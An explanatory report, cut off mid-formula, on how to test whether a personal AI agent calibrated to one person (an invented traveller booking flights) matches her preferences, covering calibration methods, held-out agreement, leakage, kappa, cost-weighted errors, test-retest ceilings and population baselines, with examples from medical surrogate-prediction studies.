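# Checking that an autonomous agent calibrated to one person matches that person's preferences

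## What it means for an agent to match one person

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, such as answering email, comparing offers and making purchases. Many of these tasks involve choices on which reasonable people differ. Two travellers with the same budget and the same meeting to attend may want different flights, and neither is wrong. An agent that books for one of them therefore has to follow that traveller's preferences. The person whose preferences the agent should follow is its principal. Calibration means adjusting the agent until its choices fit what its makers know of those preferences. This report is about how to tell whether calibration has worked.

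The question has become practical in the last few months. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes as an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals", and OpenAI launched a rival, Dots. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reported that shopping is the most common use, at an average of $200 per purchase. In December OpenAI opened Dots to its Plus subscribers worldwide. A dot can connect to a person's email and check out in online shops, but the user approves every purchase, as OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* explains. Muse has the same rule for purchases, but users can choose to let it do other tasks without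 asking each time, according to Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026). Whether that is wise depends partly on how well the agent's choices fit the user's. OpenAI promises work "done the way you would do it", as quoted in Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. An approval screen is a weak check on that promise, because a user who is shown one flight may never see the ones the agent passed over.

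### Ways of calibrating an agent

Take an invented traveller, Ines, who wants an agent to book her flights. One way to calibrate it is human-in-the-loop simulation, in which the principal makes or corrects decisions in simulated situations:

1. A simulator presents a trip and several flights that differ in price, departure time, connections and risk of delay.
2. Ines picks a flight, or corrects the pick that the agent proposes.
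3. The program records her choice along with the flights she turned down.
4. It adjusts the agent so that the agent's picks fit all the choices recorded so far.
5. It presents another trip, and the loop continues until new answers hardly change the agent.

Ines has gone through this loop 60 times. All 60 simulated bookings were for solo work trips within Europe. Each offered one nonstop flight and two with a connection, and the nonstop flight always left in the morning because of an accident in the simulator's design. She chose the nonstop flight 42 times and a cheaper connecting flight 18 times. Any bookings she answers for testing are in addition to these 60.

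Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a more elaborate loop of this kind. Their program first learns how an environment behaves, from data gathered without the user. It then composes short hypothetical episodes, and the user labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and their averaged predictions give a reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes:

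predicted reward = p(good) × R(good) + p(neutral) × R(neutral) + p(unsafe) × R(unsafe)

Here p is the probability that the networks assign to a label and R is a fixed score for that label. The program looks for episodes on which the networks disagree, episodes they score very high or very low, and episodes unlike anything the user has labelled. After each round it retrains the networks. An agent starts to act only when the user is satisfied with the networks' output, and it plans for the highest predicted reward. In a navigation task the finished agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. The users in these experiments were themselves programs, so the results show what such a loop can recover from answers that are steadier than people's.

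In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a similar cycle for today's personal agents, called Rehearsal Engineering. The developer collects traces and preferences from the user's own tools and routines, stages representative scenarios, evaluates the agent's candidate actions in them, and updates its memory, skills and decision policy. This is a research agenda, and they have not yet tested it in experiments. One risk they list is overfitting, where the agent may learn incidental details of the rehearsed scenarios along with the user's preferences. The morning departures in Ines's 60 bookings are one such detail.

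An agent can also learn from demonstrations, which are records of the principal's own behaviour. For Ines these would be her real bookings over the past few years. The simplest approach is to copy the pattern in them. Inverse reinforcement learning goes a step further and infers a reward function from the demonstrations, on the assumption that the behaviour roughly maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). A common simplification, which *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies to tasks such as driving, is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features. For a flight that might be:

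reward = −a × price − b × hours of travel − c × chance of a missed connection

Learning then means finding weights a, b and c under which the flights Ines booked score higher than the ones she could have booked instead. If she regularly pays €80 more to save two hours, the weights must make an hour worth at least €40. The formula can rank flights unlike any she has taken, but many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

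The quickest way to match an agent to a person is to tell it what to do. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a restaurant reservation and adds "be risk averse!" A short instruction like this can reverse a decision. In a medical triage scenario from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him both need treatment, and the thief's injuries are worse. An agent without special instructions treated the thief first, but the same kind of agent treated the other patient first when its prompt gave high weight to moral desert. However, that prompt described a single attribute, and a real person brings many to a decision at once.

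Interviews can supply a fuller description of a person. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK answered a survey about their values, personality, attitudes and home, and a language model turned each person's answers into a written portrait. In interviews scheduled for an hour, each participant then corrected the portrait and tried out an agent that used it to make choices about household energy.

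Written instructions work best for people who know what they want and can put it into words. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that language models tend to overgeneralise from such instructions. If Ines writes "no early flights", her agent may not book one even when it is the only way for her to reach a funeral. The researchers expect advanced agents to combine instructions with learning from behaviour and ratings.

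### Three meanings of "match"

An agent calibrated to one person could match her in three senses. It could choose what she would have chosen. It could make choices she would endorse if she had the relevant facts and time to think. Or it could make choices that serve her interests, whatever she would have chosen or endorsed.

Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent can predict a person's choices without serving her financial interests. A person saving for retirement dislikes risk and, whenever she has to pick a single investment, picks a safe one. An agent that fills her portfolio with government bonds and certificates of deposit predicts her choices very well but probably leaves her with much less money. In hypothetical figures from the broker Charles Schwab, which they reproduce, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and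 about $892,000 in an aggressive one. An agent that bought the aggressive portfolio would have served her financial interests but got nearly all her choices wrong. It is harder to say what she would endorse on reflection, because the largest loss along the way was 44% for the aggressive portfolio and 14% for the conservative one. After seeing these figures, she might move into shares, or she might decide that she never wants to live through a 44% fall.

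Whether an agent can depart from a cautious person's habits and still serve her well depends on why she is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose adviser stakes her retirement savings on an extremely risky bet. The bet pays off, and she ends up slightly richer than a safe investment would have made her. If caution was only her strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing that she values. But if she minds having risks taken with her savings, the bet itself harmed her, even though she gained money.

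The agent's role matters too. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which represents its user, from a tool, which the user uses to get a result. An agent that sends email and arranges meetings in someone's name is a proxy, and if it takes chances that she would not take, it misrepresents her to other people. It is less clear that a tool should follow its user's own attitude to risk. Fell similarly distinguishes a model that acts for a person, which succeeds if she feels well served, from a model that stands in as the person, which succeeds if it says or does what she would. In Fell's account, a personal preference agent acts for a person by standing in as her.

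Other writers differ in how close a match they require. Wu and colleagues ask for prediction, meaning that the agent must decide as the user would. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) contains a looser condition, that users should recognise the agent's actions as something they "would or could have done themselves". Ines could have taken any of several flights on most of her trips, so an agent might meet the looser condition on every booking but seldom choose the flight she would have chosen.

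Prediction is the easiest of the three to test. The tester asks the principal what she would choose and compares her answer with the agent's. To test endorsement, the tester has to give her information and time, and the information may change what she wants. Testing interests requires a standard of what is good for her that does not come from her own choices, and in the savings case the result arrives decades later. A high prediction score is therefore good evidence that an agent will do what its principal would do, but it doesn't show whether she would be glad of it.

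### Stated and revealed preferences

Even prediction has to be checked against a standard, and a person can supply more than one. Her stated preferences are the ones she reports, and her revealed preferences are the ones that best explain what she does. Ines says she never books a connection of less than an hour, but her booking history contains five, one of which she missed. An agent calibrated on that history would book a 45-minute connection if the fare were low enough, while an agent calibrated on her statement would not. Which agent matches her depends on which preferences are used as the standard.

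Clatterbuck and colleagues see reasons to match an agent to what a person says they prefer, and reasons to match it to what the person does. If people think an agent could do better than they do, they may not want it to repeat their behaviour, and "do as I say, not as I do" is then a sensible policy. But people are also sometimes wrong about their own preferences, and then their behaviour is the better guide to what they would really do. What Clatterbuck and colleagues call deep preferences lie behind both, and are the ones that would best satisfy a person's deeper values and commitments. A driver who habitually goes 30 miles per hour over the limit reveals a taste for speed, and presumably also has a deep preference for not being injured. Clatterbuck and colleagues set deep preferences aside because they are the hardest to elicit. The driver's case also shows a limit to matching of any kind,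 because other people use the road and a developer therefore has reason to refuse to copy him whatever he prefers.

Clatterbuck and colleagues leave open whether an agent should copy what a person does or what she thinks she should do, and suggest that the answer may vary with the context and the agent's role. It makes sense for Ines to decide which she wants before testing. If she wants the agent to help her stop choosing short connections, every short connection in her history counts as an error to avoid, and the test shouldn't reward the agent for reproducing them.

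The principal's choices in simulated bookings are hypothetical, and Clatterbuck and colleagues treat hypothetical choices as a source of stated preferences rather than as observed behaviour. One of their examples is a travel agent's question about two options. Option A has a long layover, with a 40% chance of a 14-hour journey and a 60% chance of a 16-hour one. Option B has a short layover, with a 40% chance of 8 hours and a 60% chance of 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who cares about journey time and prefers A is showing an aversion to risk. But people often choose differently when the outcome is real. Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that fine calibration from hypothetical choices works well for attitudes to risk, and they predict that sorting people into a few ready-made risk profiles may do better than learning alone.

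### Three kinds of evidence

Ines's agent now reproduces nearly all of her 60 choices, but this is weak evidence of a match because the program adjusted the agent until it did so. Three kinds of evidence are better. Held-out agreement is how often the agent makes the same choice as the principal in scenarios that she has answered but that were not used in calibration. In a blind comparison, a judge chooses between the agent's decision and one from the principal or another agent, without knowing which is which. User acceptance is the principal's approval of the agent, shown by her ratings, the choices she lets stand or her willingness to delegate.

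A single study can combine a blind comparison with a measure of willingness to delegate. *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), from the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a plan to give human decision-makers and algorithms the same medical triage scenarios and score how closely an algorithm's decisions align with a person's. Triage professionals would then see the decisions without knowing their source and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. However, the judges would be colleagues of the person being modelled, and they could trust a decision that person would never have made.

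## Agreement on held-out scenarios

Suppose Ines chooses flights for 100 more simulated bookings as a held-out test. The agreement rate is the share on which the agent picks the same flight she does. It means little unless the tester has kept her choices from the agent and from anyone still adjusting it.

### Running the test

For Ines the procedure would go like this:

1. The tester writes the scenarios. Here the simulator generates 160 bookings, and the tester checks that each one tells Ines what she would want to know before choosing.
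2. The tester splits them before calibration starts. A random draw assigns 60 to calibration and 100 to the test.
3. Ines answers the 100 test bookings without seeing what the agent would pick, and the tester stores her answers where the calibration program cannot reach them.
4. After calibration, the tester freezes the agent and runs it on the 100 bookings with the same information that Ines had.
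5. The tester compares the two sets of choices, using measures fixed beforehand.

Even a frozen agent built on a language model can change its answer when a prompt is reworded. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposal to use a language model to predict what treatment an incapacitated patient would have wanted. Sharadin objects that the politeness or word choice of a prompt can substantially change what such a model predicts. Earp and colleagues accept the point and call for systematic testing of prompts. Ines's tester could put each booking to the agent in several wordings, because if the pick changes with the wording, some of the agreement is luck.

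The tester also has to decide which of the agent's actions count. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone for a particular user, scores ordinary actions separately from decisions that depend on the user. Claude Opus 5, the best agent tested, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got only 69.4% of the user-dependent decisions right. It succeeded on 47.7% of whole tasks. A combined score for the two kinds of action would have made the agent look better fitted to its user than it was. Ines's test scores only the choice of flight, not whether the agent enters the right date.

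Held-out answers can also show which calibration method works. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a respondent's decisions about allocating kidneys and asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples brought little or no systematic improvement, even though they closely resembled the test cases. A small neural network fitted separately to each respondent's examples predicted 82% of the other decisions, so the examples held enough information to predict a person fairly well, but the language models had failed to use it.

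### Leaks that inflate the score

In machine learning, leakage means that information from the test reaches a model before the test. It is a common mistake even among professionals. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan which found that leakage affected hundreds of papers across 17 fields.

Near-duplicate scenarios can inflate agreement on the test set. Suppose the simulator offers Ines three flights to Milan, and a few bookings later it offers the same three with every fare €5 higher. If one booking is in the calibration set and the other is in the test set, the agent can get the test booking right by remembering the calibration one. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets for testing programs that classify series of measurements. In 41 of them, the test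 set was not independent of the training set. In one, 67 of the 180 test items were exact copies of training items. On several datasets, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the copies from the training set.

The damage depends on how readily the model memorises. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) deliberately introduced leaks into tests on 2,047 tabular datasets. When 10% of the rows were duplicates, the effect was strongest for decision trees and for nearest-neighbour methods, which answer a new case by looking up the most similar old ones. Roth leaves open whether the results carry over to text. But a personal agent that searches a memory of past answers for the closest case works much like a nearest-neighbour method, so there is particular reason to check its tests for duplicates.

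*REFORMS* recommends keeping all samples from one patient on the same side of the split. For Ines, the equivalent is to keep all variations on one trip together. However, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage to exclude dependence between the two sets when the claim is about situations with the same dependence. If Ines flies to Milan every month and wants to know how the agent will do on that route, near-repeats belong in the test. They would mislead her only if she took the score as evidence about other trips.

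Repeated tuning against the same test set also inflates the score, even if the agent never sees the answers. A developer might build ten versions of Ines's agent, each of which would agree with her on 80% of bookings in the long run. On any 100 bookings, their scores will typically differ from 80 by about 4 points. If the versions err independently, the best of the ten will score about 86 on average by luck, and reporting that score would overstate the version's agreement with Ines by about 6 points. With 1,000 test bookings, the overstatement would be only about 2 points.

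Roth measured this effect by using test scores to choose which version of a model to keep. This inflated scores on 92% of the datasets, by an average of 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Half of these datasets had more than 1,900 rows, and inflation from luck shrinks as the data grow. Tests on one person are far smaller, so luck can inflate their scores more. The developer should set aside some of the 60 calibration bookings for comparing versions, and use the 100 test answers only once. If the agent fails and needs more work, Ines has to answer new bookings before the next test.

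The principal herself can cause leakage. Ines knows that her 100 answers will be used to grade the agent. She may want it to pass and choose what she expects it to choose, which she can guess well after weeks of correcting it. Or she may apply a rule that she would forget on an ordinary evening, such as taking the nonstop flight unless it costs €100 more. In both cases agreement rises although the agent fits her everyday choices no better. The tester can reduce the effect by mixing the test bookings, unmarked, into the calibration sessions. Hiding the agent's proposals throughout those sessions would also help, but then Ines could not correct them.

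### Agreement rate and its margin of error

Ines's agent picks the same flight as she does in 84 of the 100 test bookings:

agreement rate = matching choices ÷ scenarios = 84 ÷ 100 = 84%

Another 100 bookings would probably have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n scenarios, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

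where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.84 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 76% to 90%. A second agent that scored 80 on its own set of 100 bookings could easily be the better of the two. If Ines had answered 400 bookings with the same rate of agreement, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 80% to 87%, but few people will choose between flights 400 times for the sake of a test.

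The formula assumes that the bookings are independent. If the 100 bookings were 20 trips with five variations each, the true uncertainty would be larger. The interval also applies only to bookings like those in the test, so it does not account for distribution shift, which is any difference between the tested situations and those in which the agent later acts.

When answers are scarce, a tester can use cross-validation to make each one serve for both calibration and testing. The tester divides the answers into, say, five groups, calibrates the agent on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until every group has been the test group. The average score is usable, but the confidence interval usually computed around it is much too narrow. Roth found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time.

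### Correcting for chance

Some agreement comes free. Suppose that Ines never takes the dearer of the two connecting flights, and neither does the agent, so each booking comes down to nonstop or connecting. Both of them choose the nonstop flight 70% of the time. The 100 bookings could then divide as follows:

| | Agent picks nonstop | Agent picks connecting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines picks nonstop | 62 | 8 | 70 |
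| Ines picks connecting | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If the agent chose at random but kept to its 70% share of nonstop flights, it would still often agree with her:

chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the agent has covered:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.62

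Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. An agent that always booked the nonstop flight would agree with Ines 70% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The table also shows that her agent matches 62 of her 70 nonstop choices (89%) but only 22 of her 30 connecting ones (73%).

Raw agreement can be high even when kappa is low. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients and their surrogates, the people who would decide on their behalf, about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. Surrogates predicted the patients' choices with 76.5% raw agreement over four scenarios, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. Kappa was highest for the choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates predicted that choice correctly 96% of the time, but nearly all patients wanted the drug, and surrogates identified only one of the five who would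 have refused it.

The kappa of 0.18 in that scenario depends on very few people's answers. Kappa has this weakness when almost all choices go the same way, because two or three unusual answers can then change it a lot. It is best reported with the raw agreement rate and a table like the one above.

Raw accuracy can also hide whether an agent is learning anything about the person. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used language models to predict how individuals would rate messages, given their ratings of other messages. Accuracy stayed very stable even with only one to seven earlier ratings, while kappa varied more. The researchers suggest that a few ratings may be enough to build a reliable model of a person. Another explanation is that a model can be right fairly often by giving the most common rating, in which case more information about the person would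 hardly change its accuracy. Kappa is more sensitive to imbalance in the ratings.

Even kappa is a weak test, because it compares the agent with random choice at the same frequencies. The population baseline, an agent that answers each booking as most travellers would and uses no information about Ines, will usually beat random choice.

### Graded answers

Sometimes the principal gives a rating instead of a choice. If Ines rates flights from 0 to 10 and the agent predicts her ratings, the natural measure is the average size of its error, ignoring direction:

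mean absolute error = sum of |agent's rating − Ines's rating| ÷ number of ratings

This error becomes an accuracy score when it is divided by the length of the scale and subtracted from 1, and such scores tend to look impressive. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for language models that had detailed records of the people whose answers they predicted, compared with 0.629 for random answers. If Ines's ratings were spread evenly over the scale, an agent that gave every flight a 5 would be off by 2.5 points on average and have an accuracy of 0.75, but it would be useless for choosing between flights.

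*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) attributes this to a reward for staying close to the average answer to each question. For an agent that has to choose, it makes more sense to check whether it ranks the options in the same order as the principal, because an agent that rates every flight two points too high will still book the one the principal prefers.

### Weighting errors by their cost

Ines's agent made 16 wrong choices, and the agreement rate treats them all alike. But a wrong flight on a flexible ticket is a nuisance, while a wrong flight on a non-refundable one may mean buying a second ticket. A cost-weighted measure takes account of this:

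weighted agreement = 1 − (cost of the agent's wrong choices ÷ cost if every choice were wrong)

Suppose 90 of the test bookings were flexible, where a wrong choice costs €20, and 10 were non-refundable, where it costs €300. Getting every booking wrong would cost €4,800. The agreement rate is 84% whichever bookings the 16 errors fall on. If all 16 fell on flexible tickets, they would cost €320, and weighted agreement would be 93%. If six of them fell on non-refundable tickets, the 16 errors would cost €2,000, and weighted agreement would be 58%.

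Ines should decide how much each kind of mistake counts, since a 6 a.m. departure may bother her more than losing €50. She should do this before she sees the results, when she has no reason to excuse the agent's mistakes. The measure should also be chosen beforehand. Roth found that changing the measure reversed the ranking of models on 31% of datasets, so a developer who chooses it afterwards can often determine which model ranks higher.

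Some errors are so bad that the tester wants to know whether they happen at all. Suppose an irreversible error is a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city, and the agent made none in 100 bookings. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it is r, the probability of seeing no such error in n independent bookings is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that 95% confidence allows:

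r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an agent makes no errors in 100 test bookings, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3%. Suppose an agent books 50 flights a year for Ines and makes an irreversible error once every two years on average, or once per 100 bookings. It would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without an error. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 test bookings without an error. No one will judge that many, so a purchase limit or an approval step protects Ines from rare, serious errors better than a clean test record.

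### A test on resuscitation decisions

Medicine has the longest experience with this kind of test, because doctors often have to ask relatives what an unconscious patient would have wanted. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a prototype agent to take on the relatives' role, called ACPAgent, using the language model GPT-4o. The 15 participants were all aged 40 or over, and most had personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Each first told the agent which daily activities and goals of care mattered most to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

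Each participant then went through five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with only weeks to live and a family in disagreement. In each one, the participant decided whether to accept cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and gave a reason. The agent revealed its own recommendation and reasoning only after that. The participant said whether the recommendation matched what they would want and could offer corrections, and the researchers added these responses to the agent's prompt for the next round. Each scenario was therefore new to the agent when it made its recommendation.

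Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 decisions, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen. The agent predicted the original choice in 56 cases, or 75%, with a kappa of about 0.5. Giving every participant the majority's answer in each scenario would have matched 53 of the original choices. Sim and colleagues interpret the nine reversals as a sign that the agent's recommendations influenced people.

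Kenny Choo, who led the team, told Asia Research News that he would "caution against reading 86.7 percent as a success metric" (*Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*). He said high agreement can mean that the agent captured a person's values, but it can also come from acquiescence, undue trust in automation or an agreeable model. NUS Medicine's web page about a related project, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, gives the 86.7% as agreement between participants and the system and leaves out the reversals.

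The 75% figure is the right measure of prediction. In the nine reversals, the participants may have reconsidered and reached a better answer, which would count in the agent's favour if the aim were to match the choices they endorse on reflection. But the only new argument they had read was the agent's own, and nobody asked them again a week later to see whether they still preferred the new answer.

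The average is also a poor guide to how well the agent matched any one participant. The agent matched three people on all five decisions and two others on only two of the five. Even five matches out of five are compatible with a long-run agreement rate as low as 57%. The test scenarios closely resembled the ones the agent had learned from, because all of them used the same yes-or-no question about CPR with a different prognosis or family situation. The results therefore give no evidence about agreement on other decisions that patients face, such as whether to accept tube feeding.

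### Comparing agents with human surrogates

The usual benchmark for such agents is about 68%, the share of predictions about patients' treatment preferences that surrogates got right in a review of 16 studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises the review. The studies put 151 hypothetical scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said what they would want, and surrogates independently predicted their answers, making 19,526 predictions in total. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin appointed by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy.

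ACPAgent's 75% is only weak evidence that it is more accurate than surrogates, at 68%. With 75 decisions, the Wilson interval runs from 64% to 83%, and the true uncertainty is greater because each person contributed five decisions. The scenarios also differed, and surrogate accuracy depends heavily on the scenario. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates reached 78% on a subset of scenarios, probably because many of these involved familiar matters such as coma and CPR. In one study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, accuracy ranged from 17% to 97% across scenarios. Since all of ACPAgent's scenarios were about CPR, 78% may be a fairer benchmark than 68%.

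Other predictors have been about as accurate as the average surrogate. Earp and colleagues cite a prototype by Starke and colleagues with a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 examples of synthetic patients' choices between treatments and had it predict further choices. It got 70.5% right (interval 68.3% to 72.7%). In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five example questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. GPT-4 is now an old model, and computer-generated patients are probably more consistent than real ones, so the result is a poor guide to how a current agent would perform with a real person. Cheng also found that accuracy was higher when the treatments differed more noticeably, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between tests with different questions.

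A sound comparison would give the agent and the surrogate the same scenarios about the same patient. Earp and colleagues recommend this design, with patients who can still speak for themselves. They acknowledge that it cannot establish what someone would want after losing capacity, because nobody can ask the patient then, and even a patient who recovers may have changed. Ines's case is easier because she can say what she thinks of a booking both before and after the trip.

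## The person's own consistency and other comparison points

Ines's agent picked the same flight as she did in 84 of 100 test bookings. To judge whether 84% is high, the tester needs to know how many of her own choices Ines would repeat if asked again, and how many an agent with no information about her would match. If she would repeat 99, the agent is missing a good deal about her preferences, but if she would repeat only 85, it has little room to improve. If the agent with no information about her would also match 84, calibration has not improved the match.

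### Test-retest consistency

People often answer the same question differently the second time. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) reports that in earlier experiments people reversed 20% to 30% of their choices on a later occasion, and close to 50% on some tasks, which is the rate expected from tossing a coin. The paper's own data came from 142 people who chose between the same 91 pairs of gambles twice. People may choose more consistently between flights than between gambles, because a regular traveller has experienced the results of her earlier choices.

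Test-retest consistency is how often the principal gives the same answer when asked the same question later. To measure it for Ines, the tester gives her the 100 test bookings again a month later, in a new order. She shouldn't see the agent's picks in between, because they could sway her second answers. An agent's recommendations seem to have swayed people this way in the resuscitation study.

Suppose Ines repeats 88 of her 100 choices. Dividing the agent's agreement with her by her agreement with herself gives normalised accuracy:

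normalised accuracy = agreement rate ÷ test-retest consistency = 0.84 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 0.95

A value of 1 means the agent predicts her answers as well as her own earlier answers do. The ratio is less certain than either rate, because both come from only 100 bookings. If the two errors were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.85 to 1.06.

### The best possible score

An agent can predict Ines's answers better than she does herself, so 88% isn't a ceiling on the agent's score. When she answers twice, both answers can waver, but the agent can answer consistently.

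Suppose a booking has two serious options, and each time she sees it Ines picks flight A with probability p and flight B otherwise. Her two answers agree if she picks A both times or B both times:

test-retest consistency = p² + (1 − p)²

If Ines picks A with probability p, an agent that always picks A agrees with her at rate p. When p is 0.9, the agent agrees with her 90% of the time, but she repeats her own choice only 82% of the time. The agent's normalised accuracy is then 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1, so a value above 1 isn't necessarily a mistake.

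The same equation gives the best possible score for an observed consistency. If p is the same for every booking and Ines repeats herself 88% of the time, then

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.88 − 1)) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.94

An agent that always chose the flight she was more likely to take would therefore score about 94%. Her agent scored 84%, which is 0.90 of that.

However, p is unlikely to be the same for every booking. Ines might instead be certain about 76 of the bookings and equally likely to choose either option for the remaining 24. She would repeat all 76 choices and, on average, half of the 24, which again makes 88. In that case, no agent could expect to beat 88%, because even the best one would get half of those 24 wrong on average. Other mixtures of firm and wavering preferences put the limit between 88% and 94%, so the agent has reached between 0.90 and 0.95 of the best possible score. The tester could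 narrow that range by asking Ines about a few of the bookings several more times, if she is willing.

All this assumes that her second answers are independent of her first. If she remembers last month's choices and repeats them, the 88% is too high, and so is any limit calculated from it.

Correlations have a similar limit. If Ines rates flights instead of choosing between them, the tester can correlate the agent's ratings with hers. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) gives the standard result that even a perfect predictor cannot correlate with a noisy measurement more strongly than the square root of that measurement's reliability. If Ines's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.81, a perfect agent's ratings would correlate with hers at 0.90.

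### Interviews with 1,052 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known normalised accuracy, 85%. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 people in the United States for about two hours about their life stories and views on social issues. The researchers then gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to imitate that person. Both the person and the agent answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and the person answered them again two weeks later.

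The agents gave the same answer as their person 68.85% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The 85% figure is the first rate divided by the second, so it is "not a raw agreement rate", as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* includes the comparison in its summary, which describes the agents as 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. A reader who sees only "85% accurate" will think that the agents erred on about 15 questions in 100, when they erred on about 31.

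The best possible score is higher than the test-retest consistency of 81.25%. When questions have more than two answers, it lies between that consistency and its square root, which here is about 90%. The agents therefore achieved between 76% and 85% of the best possible score.

The two-week gap also affects the ratio. Park's team could compare their participants' consistency on 131 of the questions with reliability estimates from panels that waited two years between interviews. Consistency over two weeks was higher on 108 of the 131. A longer gap would probably have lowered people's consistency and so raised the agents' normalised accuracy, even if the agents stayed the same. Reports of normalised accuracy should therefore state the length of the gap.

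Dividing by the person's consistency doesn't remove agreement that takes little or no knowledge of the person. Random answers would have matched 27% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71. With interviews, agents reached 0.85, about half of the way from there to 1, which is a real achievement but a smaller one than it seems from the 0.85 alone.

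In late 2026, Park and colleagues revised the paper and repeated their 2024 work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Agents given only interviews reached 69.4% raw accuracy on the survey, and adding people's answers to other survey questions raised this by about three points. They also tested whether an agent's answers were closer to its person's than to those of a model with no information about anyone. In a sample of 200 people, agents with only demographic information matched their person on 61% of answers and the uninformed model on 75%. Agents with interviews and survey answers matched their person on 73% and the uninformed model on 64%, so they had learned something specific to that person. The people themselves repeated their earlier answers 80% of the time.

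The results were different when participants played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on what they knew about the person. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices differed by only 0.21 between the two occasions, so more accurate predictions were possible, but using the interviews didn't produce them. The researchers attribute this to the agents acting more like earnings-maximising players than people do. Booking a flight has little in common with a sharing game except that both involve real money, but that is reason enough not to assume that an agent that predicts Ines's opinions will also predict her purchases.

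### The population baseline

The tester can measure how often an agent would match Ines's choices without learning her preferences. To find this population baseline, the tester gives the same 100 bookings to a group of other travellers and takes the most popular flight in each. Suppose Ines chose that flight in 76 bookings. The baseline is then 76%, higher than the 70% for an agent that always booked the nonstop flight, because other travellers' choices show when a connection is worth taking.

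| Comparison point | Agreement with Ines |
|---|---|
| Random choice, 70% nonstop | 58% |
| Always nonstop | 70% |
| Population baseline | 76% |
| Her agent | 84% |
| Ines a month later | 88% |
| Best possible agent | 88% to 94% |

The population baseline has a normalised accuracy of 0.76 ÷ 0.88, or 0.86. An agent that knows nothing about Ines would thus be "86% as accurate as Ines herself". A better measure of what calibration has achieved is how much of the gap above the baseline the agent has closed:

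share of gap closed = (agreement rate − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline)

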